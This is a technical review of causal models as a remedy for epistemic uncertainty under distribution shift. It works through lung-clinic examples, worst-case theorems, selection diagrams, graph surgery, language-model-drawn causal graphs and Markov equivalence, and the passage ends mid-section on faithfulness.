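# Causal models against epistemic uncertainty under distribution shift: assumed structure, discovered structure and the evidence for robustness

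## Epistemic uncertainty, distribution shift and the case for causal models

Organisations often train a prediction model on records from one population and use it on another. A hospital may buy a risk score developed at another hospital, or a bank may score this year's applicants with a model trained on last year's. Distribution shift is any difference between the probability distribution of the training data and that of the data in later use, and it often lowers accuracy by an amount nobody can predict. Causal models, which describe causes as well as correlations, are one proposed remedy. The rationale is that a disease works in much the same way in two hospitals even if the patients' ages, referral habits and billing codes differ.

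### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

In an invented example, a city clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have chronic lung disease. A cough is present in 160 of these 200 and in 80 of the 800 healthy patients, so two in three coughing patients (160 of 240) have the disease. A doctor who knew that proportion exactly still could not tell whether the next coughing patient was ill. This uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from chance variation. Uncertainty about the proportion itself is *epistemic*, which Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, attribute to missing knowledge that could be obtained in principle, even if gathering it may be intractable in practice.

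Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on what has been measured. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the features, Var(Y | x), and call all other uncertainty epistemic. On that definition, uncertainty about a die roll is entirely aleatoric for an onlooker, but none of it is for someone who has measured every relevant physical quantity. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in the two-way split itself. "Epistemic uncertainty" also has a narrower meaning, which causes confusion here. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, machine-learning researchers usually use the term for uncertainty about a trained model's parameters, which more training data would reduce.

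The narrow usage leaves out the doubt that matters most under distribution shift. The standard formula, which Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, set out, splits the variance of a prediction in two:

Var(y\* | x\*, D) = E[Var(y\* | x\*, θ)] + Var(E[y\* | x\*, θ])

Here D is the training data, θ is the model's parameters, and the outer expectation and variance are taken over the parameter values that D leaves plausible. E[Var] is the uncertainty due to chance, and Var(E) is the uncertainty about the parameters. With a well-specified model, Var(E) shrinks towards zero as records accumulate, so after another 100,000 city patients the "two in three" would be almost exact for the city. Suppose a village clinic has just as much lung disease, and its ill patients cough as often as those in the city, but a cold is going round and 320 of the 800 healthy patients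 cough. Then 160 of the 480 patients who cough are ill, or one in three, which no number of city records would have revealed.

Haußmann and his co-authors formalise this point by dividing epistemic uncertainty into four gaps. The first comes from imperfect optimisation and the second from the finite sample, and both depend on the sample size N. The third is the gap between the true relation p(y | x) and the best approximation in the chosen model class. The fourth is the distance d(p, p̃) between the true relation in the training domain and the true relation in the new one, which does not depend on N. Closing this last gap requires data from the new population, recalibration, or explicit knowledge of the domain.

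Sloman, Caprio and Kaski (2025), in *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift*, reach a similar division through a theorem. They measure a learner's epistemic error by the largest difference between the probability it gives to any event and that event's true probability in the target population. With probability at least 1 − δ, this error stays below α + B + C + D, where α is a chosen margin, B reflects the limits of the model class, C the scarcity of data and D the shift. In their example of a health model for one location, plentiful records from dissimilar places reduce C but raise D, so pooling data from more hospitals does not necessarily lower the bound.

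A model's uncertainty estimates sometimes rise on unfamiliar data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026), a network trained on one patient cohort made forecasts for 300 patients from another. Its estimated epistemic uncertainty was 1.21 to 1.47 times as high in the new cohort, depending on the measure, while estimated chance variation hardly changed (0.98 to 1.09 times). But Haußmann and his co-authors warn that such a rise depends on the method, since the calibration of most methods is valid only when training and test data share a distribution. In the village cold example, a coughing patient looks the same on paper in both clinics, so an estimate that responds to unusual inputs could stay flat.

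### The forms of distribution shift

X denotes the features, Y the target (the variable to be predicted) and E the *environment*, a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital or an experimental condition. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines distribution shift between a source environment s and a target environment t as P(X, Y | E = s) ≠ P(X, Y | E = t). Ordinary training is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which chooses, from the available functions f, the one with the smallest average loss (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the n training examples. All n examples come from s, and the formula does not involve t.

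Three forms of shift have names of their own, and the village clinic can illustrate each.

- **Covariate shift.** The features change and their relation to the target does not. The village has more smokers than the city, but smokers fall ill at the same rate in both. P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays.
- **Label shift**, or prior probability shift. The frequency of the classes changes. Suppose only 50 villagers in 1,000 have lung disease, while the ill and the healthy cough at the city's rates. P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays. Even so, a cough now goes with illness in only 40 cases out of 135, about 30 per cent.
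- **Concept shift**, or concept drift. The relation itself changes. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University count under this heading both a new P(Y | X) with P(X) fixed and a new P(X | Y) with P(Y) fixed. The village cold is a case of a new P(X | Y).

In medicine, the relation can change even when the patients do not. Course slides from MIT give the example of diagnosis records moving from the ICD-9 coding system to ICD-10. The codes do not map one to one, so the significance of a feature built from them can change from one year to the next.

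The form of shift to expect depends on the direction of causation. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, recommends the covariate-shift assumption where the features cause the target and the label-shift assumption where the target causes the features, as diseases cause symptoms. The chapter also argues that some assumption is unavoidable, using the example of a classifier of cats and dogs that is moved to a new domain with exactly the same pictures but every label reversed. Someone who sees only the training data and the new, unlabelled pictures cannot distinguish this domain from one where nothing has changed. Every remedy for distribution shift therefore assumes that something stays fixed, and a causal model is a way to specify that assumption.

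### A causal graph with four variables

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Add smoking and poverty to the clinic's records and a plausible graph is:

poverty → smoking → lung disease → cough, with a further arrow poverty → lung disease

The corresponding *structural causal model* is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term:

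- poverty = N₁
- smoking = f(poverty, N₂)
- lung disease = g(smoking, poverty, N₃)
- cough = h(lung disease, N₄)

The functions f, g and h, together with the noise, are the mechanisms. An *intervention* sets or alters the mechanism of one variable and leaves the others unchanged. The cold in the village is an intervention on cough because it changes h but not g. The wider term *data-generating process* covers all the real mechanisms that produce a dataset, including how staff measure things and who gets into the records.

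If the target is lung disease, smoking and poverty are its *causal parents*, or direct causes, and cough is an *anti-causal feature*, an effect of the target. If the clinic has no record of poverty, smoking and lung disease have an unmeasured common cause, which is called *hidden confounding*. Suppose a free programme then helps mainly poor smokers to quit. The remaining smokers are wealthier on average, so a smaller share of them is ill, even though smoking damages lungs as much as before. A model that uses smoking alone would now overstate their risk, even though smoking is a real cause of the disease.

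A *spurious association* is one that holds in the training data but can change without any change in what causes the target. Part of the link between smoking and disease in the clinic's records is spurious in this sense, and so is the whole link between cough and disease, even though cough is a real symptom. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a much cruder case, in which a start-up wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older volunteers were hard to find, so the company used blood from university students as its comparison group. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or drinking, but it would have been useless on real patients.

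### The safety argument

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) presents the case for causal features as a safeguard, and Varshney and Alemzadeh's article develops it at greater length. They take their definition of safety from the engineering literature, as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about outcomes bad enough to count as harms. Risk is the expected loss when the distribution of outcomes is known. Under epistemic uncertainty, that distribution is unknown or only partly known. ERM deals only with risk, because it minimises average loss over an assumed distribution. If the training data come from a different distribution, and nobody knows which, the uncertainty is epistemic, and Varshney and Alemzadeh regard it as a serious source of harm. Varshney adds that a web portal choosing its top story has little such uncertainty because it can test on billions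 of clicks, whereas medical diagnosis, lending and prison sentencing have a good deal.

One way engineers make things safe is *inherently safe design*, which means leaving out the hazard, for example by not using hydrogen in an airship. Varshney and Alemzadeh propose two counterparts in machine learning: requiring models that people can interpret, and excluding features that are not causally related to the outcome. They concede that this may reduce accuracy when the training and test data share a distribution, but consider the gain in safety worth it.

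The clinic example shows this trade-off. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 city patients smoke, and 150 of the smokers and 50 of the non-smokers are ill. A rule that classifies every smoker as ill and everyone else as healthy is right for 850 patients. ERM with both features would classify only the smokers who cough as ill, and would be right for 910. In the village, where a cold is going around but everything else is the same as in the city, the smoking rule is still right for 850 patients, while the rule with both features drops to 880.

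One common measure of robustness is the *shift gap*, accuracy in the new domain minus accuracy in the training domain. It is zero for the smoking rule and minus three percentage points for the rule with both features. Another is *worst-case error*, the largest error over a stated set of possible distributions. If the set includes every possible change in who coughs, the smoking rule never errs on more than 15 per cent of patients, while the other rule could err on 30 per cent, in a place where none of the ill cough and all the healthy smokers do. The smoking rule, which uses only the causal feature, does better on both measures. Yet the rule with both features is more accurate in both the city and the village, and would remain so until more than 70 per cent of healthy people coughed. Dropping the symptom limits the error under severe shifts but reduces accuracy under milder ones, so whether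 it is worthwhile depends on how severe the shifts are that actually occur.

If a clinic ignores coughs, its predictions no longer depend on whether a cold is going round, but the clinic learns nothing about whether one is. Varshney and Alemzadeh are therefore imprecise when they say that the exclusion reduces epistemic uncertainty.

Their own best example does not fit the argument neatly. In a project to predict which IBM employees would resign within six months, some of the predictive features turned out to reflect contract clauses. Staff of companies that IBM had acquired were bound to stay for a fixed period, and the pattern would not hold in future. The team found this because it had insisted on interpretable decision rules and because somebody knew about the contracts. A test for causality might not have removed the right features, since a clause that obliges people to stay is, on the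 face of it, a cause of their staying, though a temporary one.

The argument makes two claims that can fail separately. The first is that causal relations change less between populations than other associations do. The second is that people can find out which relations are causal. A new treatment or a new strain of a disease can make the first claim false. On the second, Gruber and colleagues observe that a model including everything that affects the outcome would keep the same relation across environments, but that it "can hardly be built" because the necessary variables are rarely known and even harder to measure. If causal relations are stable but the analyst has picked the wrong ones, the clinic accepts the drawbacks of a causal model without gaining its robustness. Varshney and Alemzadeh support both claims with definitions, analogies and cases, but not with experiments.

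Causal structure can come from three sources. The analyst may assume it, using knowledge of how the data arise to write down a causal graph or structural causal model before fitting anything (an *assumed model*). An algorithm may infer all or part of the graph from observational data, which are collected without an experimenter's intervention (*causal discovery*). Or the analyst may compare several environments and look for *invariance*, a conditional distribution or a model's error that is the same in all of them.

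## Theory: what an assumed causal model guarantees

An analyst who already has the right causal graph can prove a robustness guarantee without any data from the new population. The central theorem is that a predictor built on the target's causal parents has the smallest worst-case error when the features may change in any way. This holds if the records include every parent, no hidden confounding links the parents to the target, and the target's mechanism stays the same.

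### The worst-case theorem

Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, writes the target as Y = f(parents of Y, ε), where the noise ε is independent of the parents. Let F be the set of all environments in which f and the distribution of ε are the same as in training, while the features may follow any distribution. For a linear model with coefficients b, the worst-case squared error is

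max over e in F of E[(Yᵉ − Xᵉb)²]

where Xᵉ and Yᵉ are the features and the target in environment e. The theorem is that the causal coefficients minimise this quantity. They are the coefficients in Y's own equation, with zero for every feature that is not a parent.

Half of the proof is invariance. Once the parents' values are fixed, the distribution of Y depends only on f and ε, which are the same throughout F. If the noise is additive, as in a linear model, the error of a predictor equal to f is therefore the variance of ε throughout F. Bühlmann calls this step trivial and traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

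The other half shows that no other predictor has a smaller worst-case error. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) prove in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that this holds if there is at least one environment in which the features carry no information about ε. Every predictor has an error of at least var(ε) in that environment. The causal predictor's error never exceeds var(ε), so no other predictor can have a smaller maximum. Interventions of unlimited strength are sufficient to make the causal predictor optimal, but not necessary.

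### A worked example with two features

Let Z be a person's exposure to smoke, with variance 1, and let Y = 2Z + e be the lung damage, with var(e) = 4.01. The clinic records two features. X1 = Z is the cause, and X2 = cY + u is a cough score, an effect of the damage, with var(u) = 2.26. Z, e and u are independent and have mean zero. In the training data, c = 0.5.

The causal predictor is 2·X1. Its error is e, so its mean squared error is 4.01 whatever the value of c.

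Least squares also uses X2, which helps because it reveals something about e. At c = 0.5 the part of X2 that X1 does not already predict is X2 − X1 = 0.5e + u. Its variance is 0.25 × 4.01 + 2.26 = 3.2625, and its covariance with e is 0.5 × 4.01 = 2.005. The best weight on it is w = 2.005 / 3.2625 ≈ 0.615, which gives the rule

2·X1 + w(X2 − X1) ≈ 1.385·X1 + 0.615·X2

with a mean squared error of 4.01 − 2.005² / 3.2625 ≈ 2.78. In the training population the cough score reduces the error by almost a third.

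Now suppose that c changes and the clinic keeps its old weights. The prediction error becomes w(1 − 2c)Z + (1 − wc)e − wu, so the mean squared error is

w²(1 − 2c)² + 4.01(1 − wc)² + 2.26w²

At c = −0.5 the three terms are about 1.51, 6.85 and 0.85, so the error of the rule with both features rises to about 9.2, while the causal predictor's error stays at 4.01. Setting the expression equal to 4.01 and dividing by w² gives 8.01c² − 17.05c + 3.26 = 0. The two rules therefore have equal error at c of about 0.21 and 1.92. The causal predictor has the lower error only if c is below 0.21 or above 1.92. Between those values the rule with both features is better, and near c = 1.06 its error is 1.81, well below its error in training.

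The proof needs only the environment c = 0, where X2 has no connection with Y. The least-squares rule has an error of 5.24 there, and no rule can get below 4.01. So if c = 0 is possible, the causal predictor has the best worst case, even if c is never negative. But if the analyst knows that c lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the error of the least-squares rule never exceeds 3.58, and the causal predictor is worse throughout that range. The least-squares rule's advantage depends on getting the range right. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a predictor tuned to one set of interventions is at least as good as the causal one in the worst case if the real interventions belong to that set, but can be worse if they do not.

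The rule with the lower worst-case error can have the higher average error. If c varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation below about 0.64, the least-squares rule has the lower average error. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, found the same pattern in a simulated linear system with one unstable coefficient. The coefficient was 5 in training, and they drew new values from normal distributions centred on 5. The predictor that relied on the unstable association had the lower average error until the standard deviation reached about 3.1, but it had the larger maximum error at every standard deviation they tested.

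A rule refitted at c = −0.5 would have an error of 2.78 again, with the sign of the weight on X2 reversed. The cough score is as informative as before, and the old rule fails only because the clinic does not know the new c. This is epistemic uncertainty, and the causal predictor handles it by ignoring the cough score. Subbaswamy and his co-authors prove that the resulting loss of accuracy can be large. In a linear system with one unstable coefficient, the error of a predictor that knows the coefficient falls towards zero as the coefficient grows, while the stable predictor's error stays the same.

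### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

Analysts often know more than the theorem assumes. For example, they may expect doctors' prescribing habits to differ between hospitals but the biology to be the same. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced *selection diagrams* in 2011 to express such knowledge. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) defines a selection diagram as a causal graph with extra nodes marked S. An arrow from S to a variable means that the mechanism producing that variable may differ arbitrarily between environments, while all other variables have the same mechanism everywhere.

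In the lung clinic example, the arrow S → smoking represents the programme that helps poor smokers to quit, and S → cough represents the village cold. Omitting an arrow from S to a variable is a stronger claim than including one, because it means assuming that nothing about that variable's mechanism will change.

A *transport formula* combines knowledge from the old population with measurements from the new one. Suppose the clinic wants to know how many smokers are ill after the programme, and has a record of who is poor. The programme changes who smokes, while the risk for a given combination of smoking and poverty remains the same. With an asterisk for the new population, the formula is

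P\*(ill | smoker) = Σ P(ill | smoker, wealth) × P\*(wealth | smoker)

where the sum runs over poor and not poor. Say that 70 per cent of poor smokers and 50 per cent of other smokers are ill. If half of all smokers were poor before the programme, 60 per cent of smokers were ill. If a fifth are poor afterwards, the figure is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54 per cent. The clinic needs a survey of the remaining smokers' incomes, but it need not diagnose any of them.

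Often the analyst has no data from the new population and wants a predictor that works there without adjustment. The diagram shows which features allow this. Two variables can be associated through a path of arrows, whichever way the arrows point, unless something blocks the path. A *collider*, a variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head, blocks it. Conditioning on a collider or one of its effects removes that block, while conditioning on any other variable on the path blocks it. Researchers call these rules *d-separation*. A set of features is *stable* if conditioning on it leaves no unblocked path between S and the target.

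The village cold gives the path S → cough ← lung disease. Cough is a collider, so conditioning on it makes the disease depend on S. Smoking and poverty, without cough, form a stable set.

### Stable predictors that keep effects of the target

A stable set can include variables that do not cause the target. Suppose the clinic also takes X-rays, and lung disease produces a shadow on the image in the same way everywhere. The shadow is an effect of the target, but no open path leads from it to S, so the clinic can keep it as a predictor. In the worked example, if the distribution of Z can change but c cannot, the least-squares rule has an error of 2.78 in every environment. An analyst who dropped X2 because it is anti-causal would raise the error to 4.01 for no benefit.

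Some diagrams have no useful stable set. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria describe a tool that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which the hospital does not record, raises the risk of cancer, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Prescribing differs between hospitals, so the diagram has an arrow S → aspirin. The only stable set is the empty one, because conditioning on aspirin, or on its effect, chest pain, opens a path from S through smoking to cancer.

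Their remedy, *graph surgery*, is to predict as if somebody had assigned aspirin from outside, which removes the arrows into it:

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

The symbol do() denotes an intervention that sets a variable. An ordinary model would replace P(cancer) with P(cancer | aspirin), which depends on local prescribing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of patients have cancer, but 20 per cent of aspirin users in the training hospital do. Among aspirin users, 60 per cent of those with cancer and 10 per cent of the others have chest pain. For an aspirin user with chest pain, the ordinary model gives a 60 per cent chance of cancer and graph surgery gives 40 per cent. In a hospital that prescribes aspirin without regard to smoking, 40 per cent is correct. In a hospital that avoids giving aspirin to smokers, so that only 5 per cent of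 aspirin users have cancer, the correct figure is 24 per cent, and graph surgery is also wrong, though by less than the ordinary model.

For every subset of the features whose mechanisms are fixed, the algorithm checks whether the training data determine the interventional distribution, which hidden variables can prevent. Of the candidates that pass, it keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out training data. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria prove that the algorithm finds a stable predictor of this kind whenever one exists. In their simulation of the aspirin graph, ordinary least squares was more accurate than graph surgery near the training conditions and much less accurate far from them. On bicycle hire records, for which they had to guess the graph, graph surgery had the lowest error in three of eight test seasons.

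A stable predictor does not always have the smallest worst-case error. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms*, sort stable predictors into three levels. The first level leaves features out, and the second intervenes on them as graph surgery does. The third uses *counterfactuals*, the values that features would have had under a different mechanism, and can remove or replace a single arrow. Each level retains at least as much information as the one below it but may need stronger assumptions. The researchers prove that, when one feature's mechanism changes, a third-level predictor has the smallest worst-case error for any bounded measure of error. They also show by counterexample that a second-level predictor does not always achieve this.

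They tested all three levels on 278,947 emergency-department visits, of which 2.3 per cent involved sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The unstable mechanism was the decision to order a blood test, so they reweighted the records to simulate a hundred hospitals with different ordering habits. The third-level model had the lowest worst-case squared error in its predicted probabilities, though only slightly lower than the second-level model's. It did worse than the second-level model on logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes without limit. Because the reweighting follows the assumed graph, the experiment compares the methods on the assumption that the graph is right and does not test that assumption.

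*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) proves that the largest error occurs when the changed features are an exact function of their parents. A random mechanism averages the error over several outcomes, so its error cannot exceed that of the worst outcome. The analyst can therefore ignore random mechanisms, which makes the worst case easier to calculate.

### What breaks the guarantee

Each condition of the theorem can fail, and the two-feature example shows how much worse the predictions then become. The table gives the mean squared error of both rules after various changes, with the weights kept at their training values.

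| Change after training | 2·X1 | 1.385·X1 + 0.615·X2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0.5) | 4.01 | 2.78 |
| c falls to 0 | 4.01 | 5.24 |
| c falls to −0.5 | 4.01 | 9.22 |
| An unrecorded cause adds 3 to everyone's Y | 13.01 | 7.10 |
| The effect of Z on Y falls from 2 to 1 | 5.01 | 3.26 |

The fourth row is a case of a **missing parent**. Suppose that part of e is air pollution, which the clinic does not measure, and that the new town is more polluted. The causal predictor cannot account for the change, and its error more than triples. The rule with both features does better because people with more lung damage cough more, whatever caused the damage, so an effect of the target can partly substitute for an unmeasured cause.

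In the fifth row the **target's own mechanism** changes, perhaps because a new treatment halves the harm from smoke. The cough score helps here too. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria point out that no set of features is stable in this situation, but graph surgery can still produce a stable predictor by intervening on the target itself. In the aspirin example that means dropping P(cancer) and using only P(pain | cancer, aspirin). The predicted probability of cancer for an aspirin user in pain is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86 per cent, in every hospital. This is far too high wherever one patient in ten has cancer.

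**Hidden confounding** biases the predictor during training. Suppose poverty raises both exposure to smoke and lung damage from other causes, so that Z and e have a covariance of 1. A regression of Y on X1 then gives a coefficient of 3 instead of 2, with an error of 3.01. If exposure in a new town is unrelated to poverty, the error of that rule is 5.01, and it grows without limit as the variance of exposure increases. The true coefficient of 2 would keep the error at 4.01, but in a linear model with normally distributed variables and a single feature, the training data do not determine it. Christiansen and colleagues also show that when every possible shift leaves the confounding intact, even the true causal function is generally not the best choice, but its mean squared difference from any function with a lower worst-case error is at most four times the variance of the noise.

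A **wrong arrow** in the assumed graph can lead the analyst to apply the guarantee to the wrong predictor. Someone who believes that coughing damages the lungs will count X2 as a parent and choose the least-squares rule, expecting its error to stay constant, but at c = −0.5 the error is 9.2. More generally, the 2022 article by Subbaswamy and colleagues explains that an added arrow can create an open path to an unstable mechanism, and that a reversed arrow can turn a non-collider into a collider, so that conditioning on it opens a path instead of blocking one.

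Even a correct graph does not determine the shape of f beyond the training data. If the clinic has seen only light smokers, many functions fit its records equally well but give different predictions for heavy smokers. Christiansen and colleagues prove that prediction outside the training range needs strong assumptions about f, for example that it continues in a straight line.

### Where assumed graphs come from

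Most of the graphs in this literature come from people who know the field. The aspirin diagram is based on ordinary medical knowledge, and Subbaswamy and his co-authors drew another for a well-known model that predicted death from pneumonia. The model had learned that asthma patients were less likely to die, because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. Anyone aware of the admission policy could mark the arrow from asthma to intensive care as unstable. In their 2022 article, they concede that specifying a whole graph with confidence becomes difficult as the number of variables grows.

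Written sources offer more data, such as CauseNet, a large network of cause-and-effect statements that researchers extracted from web pages. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) uses CauseNet to build test problems for language models. It generates a random graph, finds a part of CauseNet with the same shape while avoiding vague entries such as "illness", and simulates data from the result. The answers come from web text, which language models also learn from, so a high score could reflect recall as well as causal reasoning.

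Language models can also draw a graph directly. In *C²DLM* (2025), a model drew the graphs in place of human experts, and two science and engineering graduates, who could consult any online source, checked the arrows. They scored the graphs at 93.4 per cent on average, leaving out the 4 per cent of cases in which the model produced no usable graph. No correct answers existed for comparison, so the score measures how plausible the arrows looked to two readers. Even if each arrow had a 93.4 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a graph with ten arrows would be entirely right only about half the time.

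How the model is prompted also matters. *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* (2026) compares three procedures for extracting a graph from text. Asking for complete causal chains in a single pass gave the sparsest graphs, with longer paths. Asking for the whole graph at once gave denser graphs with the shortest paths, and building chains step by step also gave dense graphs. The single-pass chain procedure ran on different language models from the other two, so the procedure may not explain the whole difference. Still, a dense graph and a sparse graph of the same subject imply different stable sets, at most one of which can be right.

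Some applications need a causal model's coefficients as well as its graph. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (2026) benchmarks how well language models supply these coefficients for linear models, such as the 2 and the 0.5 in the worked example. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) argues for better tests. None of this work yet establishes that a graph drawn by a language model makes a predictor more robust.

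### Testing an assumed graph

Whatever its origin, a graph usually implies that certain variables are independent once others are known, and the analyst can check this in the training data. In the clinic's graph, every path between smoking and cough runs through lung disease, so among people with the same disease status, smokers should cough as often as non-smokers. Of the 200 ill patients in the city, 150 smoke and 160 cough. If 120 of the ill smokers and 40 of the ill non-smokers cough, the rate is 80 per cent in both groups, and the data fit the graph. If the numbers are 135 and 25, the rates are 90 and 50 per cent, and the graph probably lacks an arrow from smoking to cough. This mistake would not affect a predictor built on the parents of lung disease, which are still smoking and poverty.

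The same test can detect the mistake of treating the cough score as a cause. A graph in which X1 and X2 are separate causes of Y, with no other link, implies that they are uncorrelated. In training their correlation is 0.48, which a modest sample would reveal. But the analyst can still treat the score as a cause by adding an arrow X1 → X2. The graph then connects every pair of variables, so it implies no independence and fits any data.

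Other errors escape the test because different graphs can imply the same independences. The true graph X1 → Y → X2 implies that X1 and X2 are independent given Y, and so does the reversed graph X2 → Y → X1, so the two are Markov equivalent. The test also passes if a hidden common cause links X1 and Y, even though this confounding biases the regression coefficient. Failing the test is good evidence against a graph, but the assumptions behind the worst-case theorem can remain untested even when the graph passes.

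### The converse theorem

So far the argument has run from causal knowledge to robustness. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove the other direction, that an agent that copes well with a large enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. An *agent* here is anything that makes decisions based on observations, including a classifier. Its *regret*, δ, is the expected payoff of the best possible policy minus that of its own policy.

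The proof treats the agent as a black box and recovers the causal model from its decisions. In a simplified case, a doctor must treat either everybody or nobody, and treatment is worthwhile if more than half the population is ill. The doctor is told that an outside event will make each person ill with probability q and otherwise leave them as they are. If a share p is ill to begin with, the best decision switches when q + (1 − q)p = 0.5. An observer who sees the doctor switch at q = 0.375 can work out that p = 0.2. If the doctor is then told that everyone will smoke, the observer can repeat the exercise to find how common the disease would be in that case, which is a causal quantity. Richens and Everitt show that, with enough such questions, an observer can determine the arrows and probabilities for all the variables that bear on the payoff, including some that the agent never observes.

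If the agent has zero regret, the recovered model is exact. With a small regret δ, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the more familiar converse, that an approximate causal model of all the relevant variables is enough to find low-regret policies. They measured how the recovered model's error depended on the agent's regret in 1,000 simulated environments, each with two hidden variables.

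The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The agent must have low regret under every *local intervention* on the environment's variables, and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule, for example by setting it to a constant or adding five to it.
- The agent's decision must not affect the environment variables that determine its payoff. A diagnosis qualifies, whereas a treatment that alters the course of the disease does not. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such cases.
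- The best decision must depend on the distribution of the environment, since otherwise one fixed policy would be best everywhere and would reveal nothing.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions need finely tuned probabilities, as when a variable affects the spread of the payoff but never its average.

The agent may be told which shift has occurred. This makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that copes with unannounced shifts could also cope with announced ones.

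Low regret is much harder to achieve than a good worst case. In the two-feature example, the predictor 2·X1 has the best worst-case error, but at c = −0.5 its error is 4.01 where 2.78 is possible, and as c grows the best possible error approaches zero. The predictor avoids large errors without adapting to c, and it contains only one of the environment's mechanisms. The converse theorem therefore does not imply that a predictor with a stable error must contain a complete causal model, or that a system which performs well on a few new datasets has learned one, since a few datasets fall far short of covering all local interventions. In the theorem, "learned" means that an observer could extract the information from the agent's policies. The theorem does not show that the agent represents a causal graph internally or reasons with it.

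Its most practical consequence concerns what training data must contain. Richens and Everitt consider a classifier that has to adapt to changes in both the features and the frequency of the labels. This requires knowing whether the labels cause the features or the features cause the labels. Without further assumptions, training data from one population generally cannot establish the direction, however much of it there is. Unlabelled examples from the shifted populations can in principle, because intervening on the labels changes the distribution of the features only if the labels are the cause. An analyst who cannot assume a causal graph therefore still has to find one.

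## Theory: what observational data reveal about causal structure

Causal discovery algorithms look for the causal graph in the training data, but several graphs usually fit the same data equally well. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with photographs of birds against a blue sky. If the bird's shape and the blue background predict the label "bird" equally well, the photographs don't show which of the two the label refers to. The paper concludes that independent samples from a single distribution lose the information about which patterns are causal. That is too pessimistic for some systems of three or more variables, where an algorithm can recover part of the graph if certain general assumptions hold.

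### One distribution, several graphs

With only two variables there is nothing to work with. If X and Y are correlated, Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) note in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, their joint distribution is compatible with X causing Y and with Y causing X. A third variable adds something, as three possible graphs for the lung clinic show:

- **Chain:** smoking → lung disease → cough
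- **Fork:** smoking ← lung disease → cough
- **Collider:** smoking → lung disease ← cough

In the city clinic 250 of the 1,000 patients smoke, 60 per cent of smokers are ill and 80 per cent of the ill cough. According to the chain, the number of ill smokers who cough should be 1,000 × 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 120. The fork, in which illness makes people smoke, starts from the disease. A fifth of patients are ill, 75 per cent of the ill smoke and 80 per cent cough, and 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.8 is also 120. The two graphs agree on every other combination too, because

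P(smoking) × P(disease | smoking) = P(disease) × P(smoking | disease)

and the remaining factor, P(cough | disease), is the same in both. Everybody knows that the fork is absurd, but that knowledge does not come from the records.

Under the chain and the fork, smoking and cough are independent among people with the same disease status. Under the collider, they are independent in the clinic as a whole, so 24 per cent of both smokers and non-smokers would cough. If smoking makes no difference to coughing among the healthy or among the ill, 52 per cent of smokers and about 15 per cent of non-smokers cough, which rules out the collider.

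A *Markov equivalence class* is the set of all graphs that imply the same independences. According to *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012), two graphs belong to the same class if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same *v-structures*, which are colliders whose two causes have no direct link. This result applies to *directed acyclic graphs*, in which no sequence of arrows leads back to its starting point. The 25 such graphs on three variables fall into 11 classes. Only the three v-structures and the graph with no arrows are alone in their class.

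Differences between graphs in the same class can determine which predictor is best under shift. Lung disease has smoking as its only parent in the chain, no parents in the fork, and cough as its only parent in the reversed chain, cough → lung disease → smoking. Even with unlimited records from the city, the clinic could not tell which of three candidate predictors has the best worst case.

### Faithfulness

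Inferring a causal graph from independences requires two assumptions. The *causal Markov assumption* is that every variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes, which lets us derive from a graph the independences that should appear in the data. *Faithfulness* is the assumption that the distribution contains no independences except those the graph implies, and we need it to infer a missing arrow from an observed independence.

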